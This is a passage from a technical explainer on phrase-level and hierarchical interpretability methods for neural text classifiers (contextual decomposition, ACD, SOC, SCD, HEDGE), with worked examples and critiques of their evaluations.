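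### Scoring rules for other networks

A network computes its logits through a chain of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. Singh and colleagues give each type of layer a rule for splitting its output into the phrase's part $\beta$ and the context's part $\gamma$. Applying these rules from the first layer to the last gives the phrase score and takes roughly as much computation as running the network once.

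A linear or convolutional layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a bias $b$. The multiplication splits cleanly into $W\beta$ and $W\gamma$, but the bias belongs to neither part. Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two products. Numbering the layers by $i$, and writing $p$ for $W\beta_{i-1}$ and $q$ for $W\gamma_{i-1}$, the rule is

$$\beta_i = p + \frac{|p|}{|p| + |q|}\, b, \qquad \gamma_i = q + \frac{|q|}{|p| + |q|}\, b.$$

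The calculation is separate for each number in the layer's output. If $p$ is 3, $q$ is −1 and the bias is 0.4, the phrase gets three quarters of the bias, which makes its part 3.3 and the context's −0.9. A phrase that contributes nothing gets none of the bias, so an empty phrase cannot build up a score.

Splitting the bias proportionally can create interaction scores even where the network has no interactions. Suppose three words contribute 3, −1 and 2 to one output of a linear layer, and the bias is 1.2. The first word scored alone gets 0.9 of the bias and the second gets 0.2, but the first two words scored together as a phrase get 0.6. Their interaction score is 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.5, although a linear layer only adds its inputs. Small interaction scores may therefore come from the rule rather than the network.

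A max-pooling layer keeps the largest of several values, as Kim's CNN does with each filter's matches along a sentence. The rule copies $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the position that had the largest value in the real network. If a filter gives 2.0 for one window and 1.5 for another, a phrase that lies only in the second window gets no contribution from that filter, although the second window would have the largest value if the first were absent.

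The ReLU, a common nonlinear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Here the phrase gets whatever it would produce by itself, and the context gets the remainder:

$$\beta_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}).$$

If $\beta = -1$ and $\gamma = 3$, the output is 2, of which the phrase gets 0 and the context gets 2. Without the phrase the output would be 3, so the phrase lowered it by 1, but this inhibiting effect is hidden in the context's share. For this case and two others, the table compares these shares with those from the rule for LSTMs, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can arrive.

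| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Output | Phrase's share | Context's share | Phrase's share, averaged over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The phrase's part is never negative just after a ReLU. A phrase can still lower a logit by activating units that have negative weights in the next layer, but the decomposition does not credit it for suppressing units that its context activates. In negation, for example, if "not" contributes −1 to a unit and "good" contributes 3, their separate shares are 0 and 3, while the share of "not good" is 2. The inhibiting effect of "not" appears only when the longer phrase is scored, as an interaction of −1.

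Singh and colleagues first tried extending the LSTM rules more directly, much as Fréderic Godin and colleagues did independently, but this worked poorly on deep image networks. The new bias rule made the heat maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming unrealistically large in parts of the image that shouldn't have influenced the decision. Neither change made much difference on the smaller networks for SST and handwritten digits. Their SST model was an LSTM, so the experiments don't show how well the convolutional rules work on text.

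These rules also don't cover self-attention, so they cannot score phrases in BERT. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) extended the decomposition to transformers in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*.

### Growing the tree

The clustering algorithm needs only a function $s$ that scores a phrase. Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, a doctoral thesis, gives the same pseudocode as the original paper. For text, it works as follows:

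1. Create an empty tree and a priority queue, which is a list that keeps its entries in order of priority.
2. Score every word and put it in the queue, with its score as its priority.
3. Take the top entries out of the queue and add them to the tree. A threshold $k$, set to 90 for text and 95 for images, decides how many.
4. For each phrase just added, form candidates by adding one adjacent word, either on the left or on the right.
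5. Score each candidate and put it in the queue with priority $s(\text{candidate}) - s(\text{phrase})$.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the algorithm has selected every word.

In the paper's text, the algorithm selects all groups within $k$% of the highest-scoring one, but in the pseudocode it selects the top $k$th percentile. Singh's released helper functions, which INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020) reuses, also compute a percentile and keep the scores at or above it. With 19 words and no ties, a threshold of 90 selects the two highest-scoring words in the first round, however far apart their scores are.

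The phrase "not very good", which Singh and colleagues use to introduce the method, shows how its steps fit together. The scores in this example are invented. They are −0.5 for "not", 0.3 for "very", 2.0 for "good", 3.0 for "very good" and −1.5 for the whole phrase.

| Phrase | Priority | Added word's own score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 2.0 | 2.0 | none |
| "very good" | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
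| "not very good" | −1.5 − 3.0 = −4.5 | −0.5 | −4.0 |

"Good" has the highest score, so it enters the tree first. Its only extension is "very good", whose priority of 1.0 is higher than that of "very" or "not" alone. The next extension is "not very good". Adding "very" raises the score from 2.0 to 3.0, and adding "not" then lowers it to −1.5.

Growth by single words doesn't explain how two long phrases can merge. The released helper code allows such merges, placing a group that contains several earlier groups one row above the highest of them. In the published figures, the bottom row shows single words, the rows above show selected phrases, and the top row shows the prediction. Blue marks positive scores and red marks negative ones.

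The phrases need not be grammatical. One of the published trees explains a review of an "unessential sequel to the classic Disney adaptation of J.M. Barrie's Peter Pan". Its groups include "unessential sequel to" and "classic disney adaptation of", which both end in a preposition.

Jin and colleagues later found that ACD's phrase scores correlated poorly with SST's human ratings, but this is not necessarily a weakness in the clustering, because the algorithm accepts any scoring function. *Hierarchical neural-net interpretations (ACD)*, the package page by Singh, Murdoch and Yu, explains how to substitute occlusion or a "build-up" score, which keeps the phrase and replaces everything else with a reference value. It also warns that the decomposition code doesn't work on every type of network, so users may have to write their own function for unusual layers. The code was last updated in August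 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

### What the ranking measures

Singh and colleagues call the difference in step 5 an interaction score, but it contains more than the interaction. For a phrase $A$ and an added word $B$,

$$s(AB) - s(A) = s(B) + \big[s(AB) - s(A) - s(B)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the interaction, and the ranking score is that term plus the new word's own score. Murdoch calls both the bracketed term and the ranking score "interaction", in different chapters of the thesis.

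The extra term can change the tree. Suppose "great" scores 2.0, "fun" scores 1.8 and "great fun" scores 3.8. The two words don't interact, yet the extension from "great" to "great fun" gets a priority of 1.8. "Very good" gets only 1.0 in the example above, although its interaction is 0.7. The algorithm would select "great fun" first because "fun" has a high score on its own.

This may be a reasonable way to find phrases that matter to the prediction, but it means that an early merge is not evidence of an interaction. Readers can still calculate the interaction from the scores in the tree.

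The treatment of signs and the choice of class can also affect which phrases a reader sees, even when the network and the sentence stay the same. "Not very good" has a priority of −4.5, which is the largest change in the example but the lowest number in the queue. If the algorithm ranks by signed values, as in the pseudocode, the word "not" comes out before it. The released threshold function has an option to compare absolute values, which would put "not very good" at the top. Explaining the negative class instead of the positive one would also reverse the order in a two-class model with opposite scores.

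### A review that goes wrong at one merge

Singh and colleagues illustrate the tree's use with a negative SST review that the LSTM classified as positive. The tree gives "a great ensemble cast" a positive score and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" a negative one, and both scores match what the phrases mean. The score takes the wrong sign only when the two phrases are combined.

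Plain contextual decomposition could produce both phrase scores, provided that someone already knew which phrases to ask about. ACD found them automatically.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between the two phrases, but the change of sign alone doesn't establish that. If the positive phrase scored +3 and the negative one −2, adding them would give +1 without any interaction. The LSTM's mistake would then be failing to learn an interaction, namely that "can't lift" weakens the praise for the cast. A positive interaction would require the joined score to exceed the sum of the two separate scores. Singh and colleagues don't report that comparison, and the published figure shows the scores as colours.

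The two diagnoses would lead to different repairs. A harmful positive interaction might come from misleading training examples that praise a cast and criticise the film, while a missing negative interaction might require more examples of this construction. The tree narrows the search to one merge, but identifying the cause takes the interaction score and probably some experiments with altered sentences.

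In an example from image classification, a network trained on the labelled photo collection ImageNet predicted "puck" for a picture of a hockey player. The tree showed that the network relied on the player's skates as well as the puck. "Puck" became distinguishable from the other leading classes only after the patches containing the skate and the puck had merged. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to treat skates as evidence of a puck, which could cause errors on other kinds of picture.

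They also described the SST model as a whole by running ACD on every sentence in the validation set and averaging each phrase's score over the trees in which it appeared. Among phrases of about five words, "a pretty amazing accomplishment" was one of the highest scoring and "ultimately a pointless endeavour" one of the lowest. Every listed phrase had the sentiment its score implied, but many contain a word such as "amazing" or "pointless" that would account for the score by itself. The lists therefore show that ACD selects sensible phrases at the extremes, but they provide little evidence about how the LSTM combines words.

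### The study with eleven students

To find out whether people could use the trees, Singh and colleagues surveyed eleven graduate students at their own university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class. The survey compared ACD with plain contextual decomposition, integrated gradients and occlusion on SST, ImageNet and MNIST (handwritten digits).

In one task, the students had to choose the more accurate of two models. Singh and colleagues made the worse SST model by randomly permuting 25% of the weights of the better one, which reduced test accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed explanations of both models on two sentences of five to twenty words. Each model classified only one of the sentences correctly, and it was a different sentence for each, so the students couldn't choose by counting correct predictions. Each student answered 36 of these questions, three for every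 combination of method and dataset.

The other task measured trust. The students saw four explanations of the same prediction, one from each method, and ranked the explanations by how much each led them to trust the model. They did this for three examples from each dataset, all of which the more accurate model had predicted correctly.

For SST, the comparisons between ACD and the other methods came out as follows:

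| ACD compared with | Choosing the better model | Trust ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain contextual decomposition | No significant difference | ACD higher, p < 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | ACD significantly better | ACD higher, p < 0.005 |
| Occlusion | ACD significantly better | ACD higher, p < 0.005 |

Only ACD and plain contextual decomposition beat the 50% expected from guessing. ACD's advantage over the two older methods may therefore come from the phrase scores rather than the tree. The most important comparison for a hierarchical method is between explanations with and without the tree, and the study doesn't show that the tree helped students choose between text models.

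The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, though. Eleven students answering three questions gives 33 answers per method. Even if all the answers were independent, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need a gap of about 20 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. The answers were not fully independent, because every student saw the same three pairs of sentences. Singh and colleagues reused those pairs for all four methods to make the comparison fair, but the result therefore depends on six sentences. The students could also have remembered a pair from an earlier question, although the order of questions was random.

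Another limitation is that the worse model was made by randomly changing a quarter of the weights, which may produce erratic scores that are easy to notice in any detailed explanation. Two separately trained models might differ in subtler ways, such as how well they handle negation.

The students clearly preferred the tree to plain contextual decomposition on the trust question. But this question has no correct answer, so an explanation that makes every prediction look reasonable could do well on it and still mislead readers. All the examples were correct predictions, so the study did not test whether the trees would also have increased trust in wrong ones.

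The image results were mixed. On ImageNet, ACD was the only method that beat chance at identifying the better model, but its leads over the other three methods were not significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). It ranked significantly above all three on trust. On MNIST, it did about as well as the others at identifying the better model, and its only significant lead in trust was over occlusion.

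### The robustness test used images

Singh and colleagues also report that ACD's trees are largely robust to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input meant to change a network's prediction. They tested this only on MNIST images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but changing a sentence means replacing, adding or removing words or characters, so the result is little evidence of whether a sentence's tree would stay similar after a paraphrase or a spelling mistake.

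For each image, they ranked the pixels by when they entered the tree and correlated the rankings before and after the attack. Over five types of attack, with 100 predictions for each, the average correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.76. With occlusion scores in the same clustering algorithm, the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.26, so the stability of the trees depended heavily on the scoring function.

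Singh and colleagues conclude that the trees capture fundamental features of the image and ignore noise. But the attacks changed the network's predictions. In one example, the network classified a 0 as a 6 after the attack, while the tree explaining the class "0" stayed much the same. If the purpose is to explain what the network did, a tree that barely changes may be leaving out the small changes to the image that caused the error.

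## Sampling the surrounding words: phrase scores that do not depend on one sentence

Contextual decomposition and ACD both score a phrase as part of one particular sentence, so the other words in that sentence affect the score. To remove this influence, Jin and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2020) developed two methods that repeatedly replace the words around a phrase with other plausible words and average the results. The phrase then gets roughly the same score wherever it occurs.

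### Why a score should ignore the context

Jin and colleagues set two requirements for the scores in an explanation tree. The first, non-additivity, means that a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. Without it, every interaction in the tree would be zero. The second, context independence, means that a phrase keeps the same score when the words around it change.

The argument for context independence starts from the interaction between two neighbouring phrases, $p_1$ and $p_2$. With $\phi$ for the phrase score, it is

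$$\phi(p_1 p_2) - \phi(p_1) - \phi(p_2).$$

In game theory, the interaction of two players who join a group $S$ is

$$v(S \cup p_1 \cup p_2) - v(S \cup p_1) - v(S \cup p_2) + v(S).$$

The two expressions agree if $\phi(p)$ equals $v(S \cup p) - v(S)$, which is what the phrase adds to $S$. For $p_1$, this quantity doesn't involve $p_2$. So if the score of $p_1$ changes with $p_2$, the subtraction doesn't give an interaction in the game-theoretic sense.

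With occlusion, this subtraction gives the interaction the wrong sign. In the "not good" example, the occlusion scores are −3.5 for "not" and −1.0 for "good", and masking both words gives −1.5 for the phrase. Subtracting the word scores from the phrase score gives −1.5 + 3.5 + 1.0 = +3.0, but the true interaction is −3.0. The sign always flips, because occlusion scores each part with the other part present.

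The argument only requires that neither phrase affect the other's score. The rest of the sentence could remain in place as the group $S$. Jin and colleagues go further and make $S$ empty, scoring each phrase as if the classifier received none of the other words. They want the tree to show how the meaning of a sentence builds up from single words. That aim is reasonable, but the game-theoretic formula doesn't require $S$ to be empty.

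### How context enters the earlier scores

Both earlier decompositions violate this requirement. For example, under contextual decomposition, a phrase that contributes 1 to the input of a tanh gets a share of 0.482 when the context contributes −2 and 0.762 when the context contributes 0.

The surrounding words can also affect a phrase's score through the unsplit output gate. A phrase part of 0.5 becomes 0.45 in a sentence where the gate is 0.9 and 0.15 where it is 0.3, even if words outside the phrase caused the gate to differ.

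ACD's rule for the ReLU avoids the problem, but its rule for biases does not. In the earlier example, the phrase received a total of 3.3 with a context of −1, but it would receive only 3.1 with a context of −9.

### An average over other contexts

To remove the dependence, Jin and colleagues define the N-context-independent importance of a phrase $p$ in a text $x$:

$$\phi(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\big[\, s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta) \,\big].$$

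Here $s$ is the classifier's score, and $x_{-\delta}$ is the text without the $N$ words on either side of the phrase. Randomly drawn words, written $\hat{x}_\delta$, fill those positions, and $\setminus p$ means that a mask replaces the phrase. The formula averages the occlusion score over many versions of the text that differ only in the words near the phrase.

If $N$ is large enough to cover the whole text, only the phrase itself remains from the original. The definition then becomes

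$$\phi^g(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, s(x) - s(x \setminus p) \;\big|\; p \subseteq x \,\big],$$

the average effect of masking the phrase over all the texts that contain it.

The random words have to suit the phrase, so this score differs from the score of the phrase alone. In the "not good" example, suppose the word drawn to precede "good" is "not" one time in ten and a neutral word the other nine times. "Good" adds −1.0 after "not" and 2.0 after a neutral word, so its score is 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.0 = +1.7. It would get the same score if the original text had been "is good".

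Most long phrases occur once or never in the training data, so there are too few real sentences to estimate the average from. Jin and colleagues instead draw the neighbouring words from a language model that they trained on the same data.

### Sampling and Occlusion

Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) applies the definition directly:

1. Remove up to $N$ words on each side of the phrase.
2. Fill the gaps with words from the language model, and repeat this $K$ times.
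3. Run the classifier on each filled text, once with the phrase in place and once with padding symbols in its place, and subtract the second score from the first.
4. Average the $K$ differences.

The main experiments use $N = 10$ and $K = 20$. The language model is a bidirectional LSTM. In the code from INK Lab, which developed the method, the forward direction supplies the words after the phrase and the backward direction supplies the words before it.

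Jin and colleagues illustrate the sampling with the word "very" in "The film is very interesting", replacing one word on each side of it. The replacement words and numbers below are invented.

| Filled text | Logit with "very" | Logit without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was very funny" | 2.6 | 2.0 | +0.6 |
| "The film seems very clever" | 2.1 | 1.6 | +0.5 |
| "The film is very dull" | −2.4 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
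| "The film gets very silly" | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The average is +0.05. SOC scores "very" near zero because the word strengthens praise and criticism alike. Plain occlusion would probably give it a clearly positive score, because it strengthens praise in the original sentence. With SOC, the effect of "very" on "interesting" appears as an interaction when the two words are combined.

With ten words on each side, the sampler replaces most of a typical SST sentence. The middle word of a 19-word sentence, for example, has only nine neighbours on each side, so all of its original context is replaced. The whole text, at the top of the tree, has no neighbours to replace, so its score is the classifier's actual output minus its output for padding. Scores low in the tree are therefore mostly averages over sampled contexts, and scores higher up depend more on this particular text.

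SOC needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any network. However, scoring each phrase takes 40 runs of the classifier, so scoring the 36 phrases below the top of a 19-word tree takes 1,440. Jin and colleagues mention that Shapley values could replace occlusion in step 3, which might help with long texts where distant words already push the output close to its limit.

Masking can still create unnatural inputs, especially when the phrase is long and most of the text becomes padding. Jin and colleagues considered replacing the phrase itself with sampled words too, but found no evidence that this improved the results.

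### Sampling and Contextual Decomposition

Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) keeps the layer-by-layer accounting of contextual decomposition and changes how it divides up the nonlinear functions:

1. Draw 20 contexts as in SOC.
2. Run the classifier on each filled text and record the input $h$ that reaches every nonlinear function.
3. Decompose the original text layer by layer, with $\beta$ as the phrase's part.
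4. At each nonlinear function, compute the phrase's share from the recorded inputs, whose set is $\mathcal{S}_h$:

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_h|} \sum_{h \in \mathcal{S}_h} \big[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\big].$$

5. Use the phrase's part of the final logit as its score.

Each term in the sum is how much the function's output would change if the phrase's part were removed from a sampled input. For example, if the function is tanh, the phrase contributes $\beta = 1$, and three sampled contexts contribute −2, 0 and 1, then the inputs are −1, 1 and 2. The differences in output are 0.202, 0.762 and 0.202. The phrase's share is their average, 0.389, which does not depend on the context in the real sentence.

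In an LSTM, SCD treats the products in the memory update in the same way. If the two factors have phrase parts $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and context parts $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the phrase's share is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta_1 + \gamma_1)(\beta_2 + \gamma_2) - \gamma_1\gamma_2\big] = \beta_1\beta_2 + \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma_2] + \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma_1].$$

Contextual decomposition assigns every product of phrase and context to the context. SCD assigns these products to the phrase, but uses an average context in place of the real one. INK Lab's code also splits the output gate under SCD.

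The same code differs slightly from the formula because it counts the real sentence as an extra sample. With 20 draws, the real context has a weight of 1/21. In the tanh example, changing that context from −2 to 0 would still move the phrase's share by (0.762 − 0.202)/21 = 0.027, compared with 0.280 under contextual decomposition.

BERT is harder to decompose because two of its calculations mix the phrase and the context in ways that are hard to separate. Layer normalisation rescales the vector at each position by the spread of its own entries, and a softmax turns attention scores into weights. Jin and colleagues do not decompose the softmax. For phrases below a certain length, they also leave the divisor in layer normalisation whole, assuming that a short phrase hardly changes it, and they report better results this way.

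These shortcuts probably make SCD on BERT only approximately context-independent. If the attention weights and the divisor come from the full sentence, the surrounding words still affect how the phrase's part is scaled, as they do through the unsplit output gate in an LSTM. SOC avoids this because it doesn't use the network's internal values.

### Agreement with human phrase ratings

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on the two-class version of SST. They trained a one-layer LSTM, which reached 82% accuracy, and fine-tuned the smaller BERT, which reached 92%. They used only whole-sentence labels to train both models, not the human phrase ratings. The phrase correlation is the Pearson correlation between a method's scores and these ratings, over the phrases in SST's parse trees.

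| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| GradSHAP | 0.599 | 0.540 |
| Phrase alone ("Direct Feed") | 0.489 | 0.559 |
| Average over training sentences | 0.474 | 0.496 |
| Occlusion | 0.408 | 0.490 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.186 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.307 | 0.473 |

GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with Shapley values. Averaging over training sentences estimates a phrase's context-independent score without a language model. For long phrases that never occur in the training data, this method becomes closer to plain occlusion.

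SOC did best on BERT by a clear margin, and both new methods beat the older decompositions on both networks. The ACD row reflects only ACD's scoring rules, because the phrases came from the parse trees and not from ACD's clustering. Both older decompositions may have scored low on BERT partly because they had to be adapted to it, since their original rules didn't cover self-attention.

As in the earlier tests, the SST ratings favour methods that ignore context. How well correlation with these ratings measures faithfulness is a separate question, but it is a surprisingly weak test of whether a method detects interactions. GradSHAP scores a phrase by adding up its words' scores, so it never finds any interaction, yet on BERT its correlation was within 0.003 of SCD's.

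Jin and colleagues tested whether the new methods lead because averaging cancels noise, in which case averaging the older methods' scores should help just as much. They averaged each word's and phrase's scores over all 2,210 test sentences. The phrase correlation on BERT rose from 0.408 to 0.437 for occlusion and from 0.307 to 0.376 for contextual decomposition, still far below SOC's 0.671. However, most longer phrases appear in only one test sentence, so averaging could not change their scores.

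Jin and colleagues also varied the settings. More samples gave higher correlations, and sampling the neighbouring words worked much better than replacing them with padding. Widening the window helped only up to a point, which they take as a sign that distant words rarely interact. Longer texts would test this better, because SST sentences average 19 words and a window of ten words on each side often covers most of the sentence.

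### How much sampling adds to the phrase alone

Jin's team also included Direct Feed, a baseline that earlier work had neglected. It runs the classifier on the phrase alone and uses the output as the phrase's score. This fully meets the context-independence requirement and takes much less computation, since each phrase needs only one run.

On the LSTM, scoring the phrase on its own was almost as good as the new methods. SOC led by 0.006 and SCD by 0.008, and it is hard to justify 40 runs per phrase for gains that small. A phrase like "a great ensemble cast" on its own is just a short text, and the LSTM apparently handles short texts well enough.

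On BERT, SOC led by 0.174. The gap was wider for single words, where Jin and colleagues correlated the scores with the weights of a linear word-counting model. SOC's scores reached a correlation of 0.627, compared with only 0.201 for scores from giving BERT the word alone. A single word is also the input least like the full sentences on which they fine-tuned BERT.

Part of this gap may come from how they isolated the phrase. For BERT, Direct Feed switches off attention to every position except the phrase and the marker at the front. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, kept the text at its full length and put an underscore in place of every other word. Their score, called ArchAttribute, is the logit for the phrase among underscores minus the logit for underscores alone:

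$$\phi(p) = f(\text{phrase among blanks}) - f(\text{blanks only}).$$

This is the "alone" rule from the two-word example, with an underscore as the filler. On a BERT model for SST, Tsang and colleagues measured phrase correlations of 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.794 for SOC and 0.742 for SCD.

These figures can't be compared with those in the table above because Tsang and colleagues kept only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores. This tends to raise correlations, and each method was tested on different phrases. They report similar results at other cut-offs. If the results do hold there, BERT needs something suitable around the phrase, but a row of underscores may work as well as 20 samples of fluent text. Padding did badly in Jin's own comparison, so the choice of filler seems to matter more than whether the context is realistic.

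The best argument for sampling comes from an LSTM that Jin and colleagues built to make Direct Feed fail. They trained it on both the normal sentences and isolated words with inverted labels, so it learned to classify "good" on its own as negative. Its accuracy on sentences did not change. Direct Feed's word correlation fell to −0.38 and its phrase correlation to 0.09, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 and 0.55.

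Direct Feed correctly shows that this network classifies "good" as negative in isolation. But that behaviour has no bearing on how the network classifies sentences, which is what the explanation is about. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme. Still, the experiment shows that scoring a phrase alone relies on an assumption about how the classifier treats fragments, and accuracy on full sentences does not show when that assumption fails.

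### Trees, trust and extracted rules

The paper's SST trees are the dataset's own parse trees, trimmed for readability. One of them explains a review that BERT classified as negative, although it compares the film to "a breath of fresh air". SOC gives that phrase a positive score, so the negative prediction must come from the rest of the review, which begins with "but only", or from the way the parts combine. The scores describe BERT, but the treebank determines how the words are grouped, so the tree is not evidence that BERT itself treats "a breath of fresh air" as a unit.

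The documentation for INK Lab's code shows real output with scores of 0.829 for "best", 0.095 for "film", 0.806 for "best film", 0.175 for "the" and 1.005 for "the best film". The interaction between "best" and "film" is 0.806 − 0.829 − 0.095 = −0.118, and the interaction between "the" and "best film" is only 0.024. The phrase is close to additive, so a list of word scores would describe it almost as well. The same code can also build a tree without a parser, using ACD's clustering algorithm.

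To study trust, Jin and colleagues reused Singh and colleagues' task of ranking four explanations of each prediction. The best explanation got 4 points and the worst got 1, so random ranking would average 2.5.

| Method | BERT, SST | LSTM, relation extraction |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| SCD | 2.64 | 3.23 |
| ACD | 2.40 | not included |
| GradSHAP | 2.19 | not included |
| Contextual decomposition | not included | 2.43 |
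| Phrase alone | not included | 1.60 |

On SST, SOC ranked significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). All four methods used the same parse tree for each sentence, so people were judging the scores, not the grouping. The differences are modest, and the trust question has no correct answer.

The differences were larger in relation extraction, where SCD beat contextual decomposition and the phrase alone with p-values below one in a million. In this task, a classifier reads a sentence from the TACRED dataset with two marked names and decides how they are related. No parse trees were available, so ACD's clustering built them. Because each method's scores guided the clustering, participants were comparing different groupings as well as different scores.

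One TACRED sentence, from an obituary, mentions the dead man's parents and "a sister", followed by her name. The LSTM correctly classified the two marked people as siblings. With a threshold on the scores, SCD's tree picked out "a sister" and the name as the phrase behind this prediction, while contextual decomposition highlighted much longer stretches of the sentence. With more than two classes, a phrase's score here is its importance for the predicted relation minus its highest importance for any other relation, so a phrase that supports several relations equally gets no credit.

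Other patterns from the same procedure include "chief engineer of the" before an organisation's name, for a senior member of that organisation, and "neither funny nor provocative" for a negative film review. Jin and colleagues note on their project page that context-independent scores suit this purpose well. A rule is useful only if it holds in more than one sentence, and these scores average a phrase's effect over many contexts. However, the examples are selected and come without a test on new sentences like the one Murdoch and Szlam ran on their extracted phrases.

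### What an average can explain about one prediction

Context independence helps with finding rules but is a drawback when explaining a single prediction. Jin and colleagues concede that it turns their task into a global explanation problem, where scores describe the model's average behaviour, but they argue that these scores can still explain individual predictions once they are organised in a tree.

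If BERT misclassifies a review, phrase scores that the rest of the review has not affected let a reader check whether BERT gets one of the phrases wrong in general or only goes wrong when the phrases combine. With occlusion, a low score for "a breath of fresh air" could mean either that BERT gets the phrase wrong or that the words after it cancel its effect.

But under strict context independence, a phrase gets the same score in every sentence. "My favorite" scores the same whether it is followed by praise or preceded by "used to be". Every interaction below the top of the tree is also fixed, because it is a difference between fixed scores. The sentence determines which phrases appear in the tree, but only the score at the top depends on the actual prediction.

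A context-independent score can therefore mislead a reader who wants to know how a word affected the prediction for a particular sentence. In "not good", the word "good" made the prediction more negative, but its context-independent score is +1.7. The negation shows up one level higher in the tree, where "not good" scores −1.5. In a long sentence, however, the word that reverses "good" may be far away, and the tree may not join the two until near the top. By then each branch contains many words, and the reader can't tell which of them interacted.

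Averages can also hide rare behaviour. Suppose a phrase adds 1.0 to the logit in 95% of contexts and subtracts 3.0 in the other 5%. Its average score is +0.8, and 20 samples would include only one of the unusual contexts on average. If the sentence being explained is one of those contexts, the phrase's score has the wrong sign for that sentence.

Sampling can also create false interactions. Suppose the text is "is good" and "is" has no effect on the classifier. The whole text scores 2.0, "is" scores 0, and "good" scores 1.7 because the sampler sometimes puts "not" before it. The tree then reports an interaction of 2.0 − 0 − 1.7 = +0.3 between two words that don't interact. The extra 0.3 comes from the sampled sentences, not the original text. The three scores average over different sets of contexts, so they no longer share a common group $S$ as in the original argument, and their difference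 isn't strictly a game-theoretic interaction.

Tsang and colleagues raise the related objection that SOC and SCD violate completeness, which requires the scores of separate groups of words to add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and for a blank text. ArchAttribute satisfies completeness, but only after a companion algorithm has merged all the words that interact into the same group. An explanation tree is meant to show gaps between a phrase's score and the sum of its parts' scores, so the scores of "not" and "good" should not add up to −1.5. The objection matters in cases like "is good", where the parts don't interact but their scores still don't add up to the phrase's score.

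Keeping the rest of the sentence in place would avoid these problems. To find the interaction between two neighbouring phrases, one would mask each phrase while scoring the other and leave every other word alone. This satisfies the argument from game theory, since neither phrase affects the other's score, and the result describes the sentence the classifier actually read. Jin and colleagues note in an early version of the paper that their formulation also covers such context-dependent interactions. However, a phrase no longer has a single score, because its score depends on which neighbour it is about to join. The Shapley interaction index is a compromise that averages over which of the sentence's other words are present, without bringing in words from elsewhere.

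## HEDGE: splitting a sentence where the interaction is weakest

ACD builds its tree upwards from single words, so its first decisions rest on word scores. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation), which by contrast starts with the whole text as one phrase and cuts one phrase in two at each step until only single words are left. A text of $n$ words takes $n - 1$ cuts. HEDGE needs only the classifier's outputs, so the same algorithm works on an LSTM, a CNN or BERT.

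### Choosing the cut

At each step, HEDGE computes the Shapley interaction index between the two parts that each possible cut of a current phrase would create, treating each phrase as one player. It then makes the cut with the lowest index. It calculates the index from the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text, and it replaces any missing word with a padding symbol.

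The exact index averages over all combinations of the other phrases, which double in number with each extra phrase. Chen and colleagues assume that a phrase interacts mainly with its neighbours, so they include only $m = 2$ neighbouring phrases. This leaves four combinations. Those with both neighbours or neither have a weight of 1/3 each, and the two with one neighbour have 1/6 each. Each combination needs four classifier outputs (both halves, each half alone, neither half), so each cut needs 16.

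Everything outside these few phrases is padding. Near the bottom of the tree, where phrases are a word or two long, the input contains only a handful of real words, so a "not" further away doesn't affect the index.

Even with two neighbours, HEDGE is slow on long texts. A 19-word sentence has 18 possible cuts at the first step, 17 at the second and so on, for a total of 171. A 160-word review has 12,720, although many of the interaction values repeat from one step to the next. In *PE*, a paper on a faster method, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) found that HEDGE took an average of 70 seconds to build a tree explaining BERT's classification of a Yelp review, compared with 2.2 seconds for their method.

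The score that HEDGE displays for a phrase comes from a separate calculation. It runs the classifier on the phrase $p$ alone and subtracts the highest output for any other class from the output for the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

$$\psi(p) = f_{\hat{y}}(p) - \max_{y \neq \hat{y}} f_y(p).$$

This is close to the "phrase alone" baseline that Jin and colleagues tested, and it is context-independent in their sense, but it doesn't subtract the output for an empty text. If a two-class classifier gives padding a 0.60 probability of being negative, every word with no effect scores 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 in a negative review.

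### "A waste of good performance"

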